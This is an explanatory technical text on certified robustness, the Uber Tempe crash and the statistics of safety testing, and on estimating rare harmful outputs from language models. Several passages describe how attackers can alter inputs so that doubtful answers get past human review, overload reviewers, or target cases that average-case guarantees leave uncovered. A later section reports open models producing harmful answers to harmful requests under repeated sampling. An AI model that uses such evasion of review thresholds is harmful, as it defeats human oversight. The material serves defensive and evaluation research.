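Hiding the score would not remove the problem, as Yaldiz and colleagues acknowledge. Answers that a pharmacist checks take longer, so users of the hospital assistant could still tell whether a score was above or below 80%. An attacker could also practise on a copy of the model if its developer has published it. And hiding the score would hurt honest users, since a nurse who can't see that an answer scored 55% won't know to treat it with caution.

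### Randomized smoothing

Defences tested against known attacks may fail against new ones, so researchers have looked for certificates. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to an input within a stated limit will alter the output. The most widely applicable method is randomized smoothing, which treats the model as a black box. For an image classifier, it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
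2. Classify every copy and choose the label that wins the most votes.
3. Use the winner's share of the votes, p, to work out how far the share could fall if an attacker altered the original image.

The size of the attack is its radius r, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the altered image is within radius r of the original, the winner's share is still at least

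Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With p = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the share can't fall below 78%. The label still wins, because it has more than half of the votes.

The formula comes from the worst possible classifier. Among classifiers that give the label 90% of the votes on the original image, the one that loses votes fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, so every step moves the noisy copies straight towards it. The boundary is σ × Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.64 from the original image. After a step of 0.25 it is 0.39 away, and 78% of the noisy copies are still on the right side. Any other classifier that starts with 90% of the votes keeps at least 78% after the same step.

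The true share p is unknown, so the operator must estimate it from samples. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, the zero-failure bound shows only that p is at least about 97%, which certifies a radius of 0.94. If 2,000 copies all agree, the bound rises to 99.85% and the radius to 1.48. Certifying larger changes therefore takes more runs of the model.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, measured this on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, with σ = 0.5. They used 50 runs per image to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. The method certified 70.1% of the images at radius 0.14 and 54.7% at radius 0.5. At radius 0.14, only 56.1% of the images were both certified and correctly labelled, so about one in five certified labels was wrong. For those images, the certificate proves only that a small change can't alter the wrong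 label.

### Certified confidence and certified calibration

Smoothing can also protect a confidence score. The operator averages the confidence over many noisy copies of the input. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, trace this method to work by Kumar and co-authors in 2020. Because each score is between 0 and 1, the same formula limits how far the average can fall, and changing its minus sign to a plus gives the limit on how far it can rise. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, an average confidence of 0.90 must stay between 0.78 and 0.96.

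An operator could use these limits to stop attackers from getting doubtful answers past a reviewer. Suppose a hospital sends image diagnoses with confidence below 0.80 to a doctor. An attack of radius 0.25 can raise a score of 0.80 to 0.91 at most, so the hospital can raise its threshold to 0.91. Every diagnosis that scored below 0.80 before the attack then goes to the doctor.

The higher threshold makes false alarms easier to cause. The doctor now also checks every unaltered diagnosis with a score between 0.80 and 0.91. The attacker can push a diagnosis with a score of up to 0.97 below the new threshold, compared with 0.91 before.

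Emde, Pinto and co-authors proposed certified calibration in 2023. It bounds how bad the calibration error can become when an attacker may alter every input within a limit. The limits on individual scores show how much damage is possible. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 images a smoothed confidence of 0.90, and 900 of the labels are right. The ECE is zero and the Brier score is 0.09. The worst attack of radius 0.25 lowers the confidence of the 900 right labels to 0.78 and raises that of the 100 wrong ones to 0.96, and leaves the labels unchanged. Then

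ECE = 0.9 × (1 − 0.78) + 0.1 × 0.96 ≈ 0.29

and the Brier score rises to about 0.135. Every wrong label now has a higher score than every right one, so the AUROC is 0.

To do this much damage, the attacker has to know which labels are wrong, so real attacks would probably fall well short of the bound. But a certificate has to cover the worst case, and for a score that was perfectly calibrated before the attack, it could guarantee only that the ECE stays below 0.29. The bound covers the worst possible alterations but still averages over images, so an attacker who altered only ten images, all of them dangerous tumours, would barely change the ECE.

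### Conformal sets under attack

Conformal sets keep their coverage only when new inputs resemble the calibration data, so even a change to an image that people can't see can make coverage fall sharply. Robust conformal prediction requires that

P(right label is in the set for every allowed change to the input) ≥ 1 − α

Most versions rely on a worst-case conformity score. Here a high conformity score means that a label fits the input well, and the ordinary set contains every label with a score above a threshold. When an altered image arrives, the operator doesn't know the original, only that it is within radius r of the altered one. For each label, the operator computes an upper limit on the score at any image within that radius, and includes the label if the limit is above the threshold. Every label in the ordinary set for the original image scored above the threshold there, so its upper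 limit is above the threshold too. The robust set for the altered image therefore contains the whole ordinary set for the original, including the right label if it was there.

The operator can also compute in advance the lowest score that an attacker could cause for each calibration example, and set the threshold from those scores. In both versions, the direction of the allowed change matters when the change isn't symmetrical. If an attacker can insert words into a text, an operator who receives the altered text has to consider versions of it with words deleted.

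Robust sets now take much less computation. Gendler and co-authors (2021) averaged the conformity score over noisy copies of the input and limited its change in the same way as for a smoothed confidence. According to Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, such methods typically need about 10,000 runs of the model per input to keep the sets reasonably small. A 2024 successor used more information about how the scores vary, but its sets grew considerably with fewer than about 2,000 runs. At high coverage or large radii, its sets could include every label, which satisfies the guarantee but gives the user no information.

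Zargarbashi and Bojchevski reduced the number of runs needed to about 150 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. They record only whether each noisy score passes a fixed cut-off. Calibration might then show that, for nine in ten calibration images, the right label passes on at least 90% of noisy copies. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, an attack can't lower a 90% share below 78%, so the operator includes any label that passes on at least 78% of the copies. One calculation covers every image because the limit depends only on the share. Counting yes-or-no results also allows a smaller margin for sampling error than averaging scores does.

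*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) uses a single noisy copy of each input and applies the smoothing limit to the coverage itself. The operator calibrates for coverage far enough above the target that an attack cannot lower it below the target. The table applies the paper's formula to a 90% target with σ = 0.5. The last column gives the smallest calibration set for which the conformal threshold exists.

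| Radius of the attack | Coverage to calibrate for | Minimum labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 90% | 9 |
| 0.25 | 96.3% | 26 |
| 0.5 | 98.9% | 88 |
| 1 | 99.95% | about 1,900 |

The sets are similar in size to those of the single-certificate method, which needs at least 70 to 110 runs for the same result. But the guarantee is slightly weaker. Earlier methods ensure that if the set for the original image contains the right label, the set for the altered image does too. The one-sample method ensures the coverage rate only on average over the random noise. The guarantee also holds only if the attacker doesn't know the noise in advance. If the operator reuses the same noise, the attacker can design a change that breaks the coverage.

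All these methods limit how often the sets miss the right label, but none of them limits the size of the sets. If the hospital sends a diagnosis to a doctor whenever the set contains more than one label, an attacker can still try to enlarge the sets and overload the doctor with cases. Wrong diagnoses can also still get through without reaching a doctor, because up to 10% of the sets may miss the right label, and those sets may contain just one wrong label.

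### Cheaper certificates with occasional errors

Few of the images a system receives come from attackers, so running a model 2,000 times on every image seems wasteful. In the 2026 paper, Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the certificate with a test that takes little compute but is sometimes wrong. The test adds noise to the image once and approves the label if the model's score for that label is above a threshold. The threshold keeps false approvals, meaning approved images whose label an attack has changed, below 5% of all images on average over future inputs.

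The threshold is set by running the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. Small changes can't alter the label of an image that passes, so only the images that fail can lead to false approvals. The threshold has to be high enough that the single-copy test rarely approves those. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, an attack can raise the approval rate from 2.7% to 5%, so the test may approve at most 2.7% of uncertified images before any attack. At r = 0.75 the limit is only 0.08%, and it would take about 1,200 calibration images to show that the rate is this low, so the single-copy test gives no result at that radius.

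At radius 0.14, the quick test approved 56.1% of the ImageNet images, compared with 70.1% for the full certificate. The quick test needs one run, or 51 including those that choose the label. Running the full certificate on every image that the quick test rejects raises the share to 72.4%, with an average of 829 runs. This is slightly higher than the full certificate's share because it includes some false approvals. Methods that analyse the network directly also need only one run and allow no false approvals, but the best one in the comparison certified and correctly labelled 41.2% of the images, while the quick test approved and correctly labelled 48.5%.

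Despite the 5% limit, false approvals could make up 8.9% of all approvals (5 / 56.1), because the limit is not a share of approvals and the test approves only 56.1% of images. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the method for uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate. It would not be enough for a system in which a single false approval could kill someone.

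### Small changes to images and large changes to text

A radius of 0.14 is a very small change to an image. A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. If an attacker spreads the change evenly, each value moves by less than a tenth of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The attacker can instead change a single value by 36 steps. A sticker, a rotation or a different camera angle changes the image by far more than the limit allows.

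Certificates for text measure the size of an attack by the number of edits, because text has no equivalent of a slight change in brightness. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested one on a small language model that sorts news articles into four topics. The table shows how many articles they could certify when an attacker may insert a few tokens.

| Tokens the attacker may insert | Full certificate | Cheap test |
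|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% |

At five tokens, the low-compute test approves 4.5% of the articles. The guarantee allows up to 5% false approvals, so it would be met on these articles even if every approval were wrong.

A real attacker would also change far more than five tokens. Obadinma and Zhu's random-word baseline added 20 words to the system prompt, and someone who rewords a question can replace nearly all of it and keep the meaning. Their similarity measure limited how much the meaning could change, but nobody can list every sentence with the same meaning, so there is no set of inputs for a proof to cover. Smoothing can only account for the number of edits, which is large for a reworded question even though the meaning barely changes.

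A certificate defined by the number of edits also covers edits that should change the answer. If someone adds the word "not" to a question about whether a patient is allergic to penicillin, the correct answer may be the opposite. A model guaranteed to give the same answer after any one-word insertion would have to ignore the "not". Small changes to an image rarely change the correct answer, which is one reason certificates suit images better than text.

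The hospital assistant also differs from a four-topic classifier in that it writes free text. Two noisy copies of a question rarely produce identical answers, so the operator needs a rule for which answers count as the same. The assistant may also write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it states a confidence, so 150 runs per question would take a lot of compute and 2,000 would be impractical. A one-run method would avoid most of this computation, but the operator would still have to define a set of allowed changes that includes realistic attacks.

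### The inputs behind the attack

Certificates from ordinary randomized smoothing hold for each certified image individually, except for a small chance of sampling error. Robust conformal sets and the low-compute test give weaker guarantees, which hold for the worst allowed change to an input but only on average over the original inputs. As with ordinary conformal sets, the average can hide a small group, such as scans of a rare tumour, in which every set misses the right diagnosis.

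An attacker can exploit an average-case guarantee by choosing which cases to attack. Suppose a system has robust 90% coverage on 1,000 scans, meaning that for at most 100 of them, a tiny change could remove the right diagnosis from the system's prediction set. An attacker who alters scans at random succeeds at most one time in ten on average, but one who can identify the vulnerable scans and alters only those succeeds every time. The guarantee holds in both cases because it limits the share of vulnerable scans, not the share of successful attacks.

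The guarantees also require that the original inputs come from the same population as the calibration data and that the attacker only alters them. This fits a hospital scanner whose images someone tampers with on the way to the classifier, but not a public chatbot, where the attacker writes the whole prompt and there is no untampered original. Zargarbashi and colleagues state this condition in the 2026 paper and add that errors can exceed the limit for rare classes and in particular regions of the data. An attacker who can choose the original input can pick one from those regions.

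## A driverless car's confidence and the fatal-crash target

A driverless car encounters difficult inputs even when nobody is attacking it, because people cross roads in places engineers didn't plan for. Its software detects objects, labels them and predicts where they will go, and can attach a confidence score to each detection in each image. But a regulator deciding whether to allow the car on the road cares about deaths per mile. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a test fleet could drive for years without a fatal crash. To estimate deaths per mile from confidence scores, a developer has to know whether errors in successive images tend to happen together.

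### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat, but the software was driving. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

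The car's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away and the car was travelling at 44 mph. After that, the car's labels for her came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
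| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Not moving, or along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software used the labels to predict movement. It generally predicted that a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that whenever a label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. It therefore could not determine that the woman was walking steadily across the road.

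The software never labelled her as a pedestrian, and doing so would have only partly solved the problem. Uber's design assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. Away from crosswalks, the software could predict a pedestrian's path from her observed speed, but only while her label stayed the same.

The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the woman was about 22 metres away. It could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and had to build up to that gradually, so the car could not stop in time. The software also waited one second before responding, a delay Uber had added because it worried that the car would brake hard for false alarms and expected the operator to take over in a real emergency. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to soften a crash, so after the delay it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown,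 and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

A correct prediction slightly earlier would probably have saved her. The speeds in the NTSB's timeline imply that the car was about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact and needed about 42 metres to stop within its own braking limits. At that moment, the software classified her as a bicycle and predicted that it would travel along the next lane.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. The agency also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. Uber disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the braking system avoided the collision in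 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

### Confidence in the wrong set of possibilities

The NTSB describes labels, predicted paths and braking decisions, not confidence scores, so what follows about confidence is inference.

The software detected an object in the road for the whole 5.6 seconds, and its detection score could have been high, correct and perfectly calibrated throughout. But it mislabeled the object and predicted its path wrongly, so calibrated detection scores are not enough to show that a car avoids pedestrians.

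Calibrated label scores might not have helped either. If the software had given a 50% probability to "vehicle" and 50% to "bicycle", it would still have been confident that the object would stay out of the car's way, because it predicted that vehicles and bicycles would both travel along the lane. Doubt about the label helps only if at least one of the possible labels leads to a prediction that the object will cross.

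The software's design did not account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The probabilities assigned to a list of possibilities have to add up to 100%, even if the list leaves out the true one. Such a system can still look well calibrated over many trips, because most objects in traffic lanes travel along them.

Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. The company's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode, and none involved hitting a pedestrian. But operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks. Although Uber's training covered this hazard, its software had no explicit way to predict it.

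### From one image to one encounter

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in one image in 1,000, and a car takes ten images before it has to brake. If the errors are independent, the probability of missing her in all ten is 0.001¹⁰ = 10⁻³⁰. If the misses have a cause that affects all ten images, such as dark clothing or fog, the probability is 0.001. A calibrated detector could report 99.9% confidence in each image in both cases.

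Most real detectors are probably somewhere in between. Let d be the chance of a miss per image in a given encounter, so d is high in hard encounters and low in easy ones. If misses are independent once d is fixed, the probability of missing a pedestrian in all ten images is the average of d¹⁰ over encounters. In each row of the table, d averages 0.001 and the detector makes errors only in the hard encounters.

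| Share of encounters that are hard | Miss rate per image in hard encounters | Probability of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | 10⁻³⁰ |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 10⁻¹² |
| 1 in 500 | 50% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 10⁻³ |

If a pedestrian crosses the car's path once every 100 miles and one in ten complete misses kills someone, the last row gives 10⁻³ × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ deaths per mile, or 100 per 100 million miles, about 92 times the human rate. The row above it gives 0.2 per 100 million miles, about a fifth of the human rate. The detector's average error per image is the same in both rows, so a developer who knows only that average can't tell whether the car meets the target.

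The same calculation applies to backup systems. If two detectors have the same miss rate d in each encounter and otherwise fail independently, the chance that both miss is

average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d

In the third row of the table, the average of d² is 0.002 × 0.25 = 0.0005, which is 500 times the 0.000001 for full independence. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) use this reasoning in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* to explain why separately written programs often fail together. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too. They cite experiments in which using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply.

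### The zero-failure bound

A developer could avoid these assumptions by driving the whole car and counting deaths. Suppose the chance of a fatal crash is p per mile and the miles are independent. The probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer can reject a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence when this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

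The last step uses ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. If n trials pass without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. For the 50,000 trips in Tempe, the limit was 3/50,000, or one struck pedestrian in about 17,000 trips, and a rate of one death in 50,000 trips is well below that limit.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the formula to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. Kalra and Paddock note that car makers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, which would reduce the distance to about 64 million miles. However, a fleet with exactly the human death rate would then pass half the time.

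A single death would increase the distance needed to about 435 million miles. The calculation also gives only an upper limit, and showing that the cars are safer than people takes much longer:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate is no higher than the human rate, with no deaths in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Death rate is known to within 20%, if it is about the human rate | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
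| Death rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 500 years |
| Injury rate is no higher than the human rate, with no injuries in the test | 3.9 million | 2 months |

The distance in the third row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, the distance needed would be 215 billion miles.

The human rate also fell, from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars became safer, so a target set at the start of decades of testing may be out of date by the end. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it might be impossible to gauge driverless cars' safety accurately until many of them are on the road.

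When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in automated mode, too few to compare injuries or deaths with those of human drivers. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reported about 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, with about 80% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would cause about 98 reported injuries over that distance, enough for a meaningful comparison, although Waymo's figures come from the company itself. Human drivers would cause only about 1.4 deaths over the same distance, and a fleet exactly as dangerous would have none about a quarter of the time, so a death-free record of that length would be encouraging but far from conclusive.

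A bound on deaths per mile is still a bound on the average over the miles in the test. If the hardest 1% of miles are those at night among pedestrians, a fleet that drives 275 million miles without a death has driven only 2.75 million of those miles. At 95% confidence, the death rate on them could be as high as 109 per 100 million miles.

The RAND argument also assumes that the car and its pattern of use stay the same throughout the test. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini on this point. Developers update their software often, and strictly speaking, each update starts a new count unless the developer can show that the change did no harm.

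### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft makers face a stricter target, usually fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours of operation for each critical system on a civil airliner. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is not excessive, because it still allows about a 10% chance that a given system causes at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

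To support this target, the zero-failure bound requires 3 × 10⁹ hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also mention a processor for urban trains with a limit of 10⁻¹² failures per hour, which would take about 340 million years of failure-free testing. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recall that requirements of this kind prompted their original paper.

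They reach almost the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with test results. If an observer starts with no knowledge at all and sees a system run for t₀ hours without a failure, then

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After t₀ hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another t₀ hours without one. An observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of seeing a billion more.

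A strong prior belief can take the place of testing, but then most of the final confidence comes from that belief. In one of their examples, an observer wants a median time to the next failure of one million hours but can test for only 1,000. In a simple form of their formula, the median after the test is the median before it plus the length of the test. The observer therefore has to start with a median of 999,000 hours, and the test adds the last 0.1%.

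Finding and fixing faults during testing has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system that had an estimated mean time to failure of 289 hours after 6,380 hours of testing. After 74,364 hours, almost twelve times as long, the estimate was only 1,054 hours. Frequent faults appear early and programmers remove them, which leaves the ones that rarely cause trouble. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how dangerous that fault might be.

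Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached the same conclusion about life-critical software in 1993. They argued that modeling how software improves during testing doesn't remove the need for impractically long tests, and that engineers can't assume separately written versions of a program fail independently.

These arguments don't rule out highly reliable systems. Littlewood and Strigini point out that telephone switches in the US Bell network reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year for a long time. But they claim that nobody could have shown this by testing before the switches went into use.

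### Evidence from outside the test

Since testing alone can't support such claims, developers need other evidence, such as their record with earlier products. If a method has produced n acceptable products out of n, and the observer had no opinion at the start, the probability that the next one will also be acceptable is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, and reaching 99.9% takes 998 out of 998. This is optimistic, since it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and there is no agreed measure of how similar two programs are.

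Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers at City University in London later developed, asks for less prior knowledge. The assessor does not have to describe a complete prior belief, only to state a probability θ that the death rate is at most some low value ε. The method then assumes the worst about everything else. To check whether the rate is at most a target b after n miles without a death, it uses

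confidence ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The worst case puts all the probability of rates at or below ε on ε itself, and the rest just above b, where a death-free record is most likely to mislead. If b is the human rate and ε is a tenth of it, an assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is ten times safer than people needs about 76 million death-free miles to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe. One who starts 80% sure needs about 159 million, and one who starts 50% sure needs about 300 million, slightly more than the zero-failure bound.

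The assessor's prior belief has to be that the car beats the target by some margin. If the belief is only that the car meets the target, then ε = b, the miles cancel out of the formula, and no amount of driving raises the guaranteed confidence. The method makes the role of prior belief explicit, but someone still has to justify being 90% sure that a car is ten times safer than people before it has driven the miles.

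Redundancy can provide some of that justification if the backup differs enough from the main system. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a design that yields a simple formula for the probability of failure by pairing a complex main channel with a backup so simple that it may contain no faults. The system fails only if the main channel fails and the backup has a fault. If the main channel fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the backup is imperfect, the probability of failure is at most 0.0001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per demand.

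This multiplication is safer than multiplying two failure rates, because a hard input makes the main channel more likely to fail but can't change whether the backup contains a fault. *Design for Validation* similarly recommends designing a system so that its reliability doesn't depend on quantities engineers can't measure accurately.

A driverless car's backup also has to detect the pedestrian. Nobody can plausibly claim that an emergency brake never misses a person in the dark, so the argument for a possibly perfect backup doesn't apply directly. Volvo's system would still have been valuable in Tempe, because it could recognize pedestrians and brake for them without using Uber's labels or predicted paths.

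Simulation lets a developer test rare encounters as often as needed and then weight the results by how common those encounters are. Researchers also use this approach for rare harmful outputs from language models. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation, tests of specific scenarios and pilot studies, but expect some uncertainty to remain even after all of these. A simulation can be wrong about how often an event happens, how sensors respond to it or how people behave.

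A simulation also covers only the scenarios that someone includes. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks. It then replayed the sensor data from the crash. According to the company, the new software labelled the woman correctly at 88 metres and started to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The replay is good evidence that Uber fixed this fault, but it provides little evidence about faults that engineers haven't found.

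Mechanical engineers can also overload a part until it breaks and rely on the safety margin. A beam that holds twice its intended load will almost certainly hold the intended load. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually has no such margin, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than when some measurable stress gets too high. The woman in Tempe, for example, put no more load on the software than any other pedestrian would.

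### Performance by driving situation

Recent work tries to show where the evidence is thin before a crash does. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide a car's operating conditions into situations, such as fog at dawn, and estimate performance in each one separately. They trained YOLOv12-Large, an object detector, on a public set of driving images and measured its recall, the share of labelled people that it found. Their estimates combine the counts with a weak prior:

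estimated recall = (found + 1) / (found + missed + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (found + missed + 2)

The uncertainty runs from 1 with no data towards 0 as the observations accumulate.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
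| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

People in fog at dawn or dusk make up fewer than one in 1,000 of the total. If the detector had missed all 22 of them, overall recall would have fallen by only 0.02 percentage points. Hallucination scores have the same weakness when they are wrong on a rare topic.

The detector found 5 of 22 people, so its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 45%. Even 45% is well below the overall recall, so the detector probably has a real weakness in fog. Herd and colleagues suggest that the operator either keep the car off the road in these conditions or collect more data. The data included only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The method estimates recall for this case at 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, which is more sensible than the raw figure of zero but mostly reflects the prior.

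Recombining the situations gives the same average recall, 65.3%, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty as pooling all the data. The extra uncertainty comes from situations with few examples and from not knowing how often each one occurs on the road.

These recall figures count every labelled person in single images, including small and distant ones, while a moving car gets many images of the same person, so they are not crash rates. Herd and colleagues treat failures within a situation as independent trials with a constant probability. This is more realistic than assuming one probability for all driving, but it doesn't account for errors shared between images.

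The method depends on the list of situations and on assigning images to them correctly. When the researchers deliberately moved some clear-day results into the foggy category, the estimate for fog became too optimistic. Their example divided images by weather and lighting, not by what pedestrians were doing, so a test like this could have shown good recall for clear nights in Tempe and missed the problem with people who cross away from crosswalks. Adding a category for such crossings would help, but each new division leaves less data per situation.

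### Updating the safety argument on the road

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers usually write one before deployment, but in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) propose updating the confidence in a safety case's claims while the system runs. They attach a safety performance indicator to a claim in the argument. The indicator is a measurement with a pass-or-fail threshold.

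One example is a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before deployment, it found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, a recall of 95.7%, which supports the claim that the detector works well enough. In a driving simulator, a monitor then counts an image as a violation if the detector misses more than a threshold share of the cones within a set distance.

The monitor groups the images into windows. Windows without violations gradually raise confidence in the claim, while violations lower it immediately by moving belief in the claim to disbelief. In an ordinary Bayesian update, a few failures among thousands of successes would barely change the estimate. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues chose a faster reaction because they valued a prompt response to safety problems over an exact Bayesian update. As a result, their confidence figure is no longer a probability in the usual sense, and a confidence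 of 95% does not mean a 5% chance of failure.

Indicators like this produce far more data than fatal crashes do, so they are useful long before 275 million miles of driving. But the position of every cone is known in the simulator, while a monitor on a real car needs another way to find out what the detector missed, such as a second sensor or a person who reviews recordings. If the monitor relies on the same detector, it will miss the same objects. The method also assumes that windows are independent, but the thousands of images a car produces during an hour in fog are not separate tests.

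Some indicators can be measured without knowing the correct answer. In Tempe, the label for a single object changed several times within about four seconds, and a monitor could have counted such changes on earlier trips. It could also have compared each predicted path with the path the object then took. Operators had already encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and every wrong prediction about one of them would have been evidence against the claim that the car could anticipate pedestrians.

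## Rare harmful outputs among billions of queries

A developer who tests a language model before release has the same problem as a company with a small fleet of driverless cars, because the public will use the product far more than any test can. If a model writes a harmful answer, such as a workable plan for a fraud, once in a million queries, a test of 10,000 queries would miss the problem 99% of the time. Over a billion queries, the model would write about 1,000 harmful answers. People send language models billions of queries every day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*).

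Under the zero-failure bound, a developer relying on testing alone would need 3 million queries without a harmful answer to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate of harmful answers is at most one in a million. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate such tail probabilities from a few hundred or a few thousand samples.

### The same question asked 10,000 times

A language model draws each token at random from the probabilities it computes, so it can refuse a query once and comply the next time. Let Q(c) be the probability that the answer to query c is harmful. The rate of harm is the average of Q(c) over the queries that people send, and as with missed pedestrians, the average doesn't show whether a few queries account for most of the harm. If they do, a developer can find them and train the model to refuse them, but until then any user who discovers one can get harmful answers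 repeatedly.

Safety tests often take only one answer per query. To measure what this misses, Angell and colleagues used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, none of which included a trick to get around the model's safety training. They took one answer per request from each of five small open models, always choosing the most probable next token. Then they sampled 10,000 answers to every request. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted answers graded 0.75 or higher as harmful.

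| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The grader's mistakes could account for part of the increase. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model never wrote anything harmful. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such graders make errors. Nobody can estimate a harm rate far below the grader's error rate without checking the flagged answers by hand.

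### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Wu and Hilton posed the estimation problem in its current form in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They studied how often a model that always picks its most probable next token would output a particular rare token on random inputs. Ordinary sampling is impractical when that probability is one in a billion, so they compared estimators that need less computation. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues studied a problem closer to deployment. They used the harm probabilities of a small set of test queries to predict the highest harm probability among vastly more queries.

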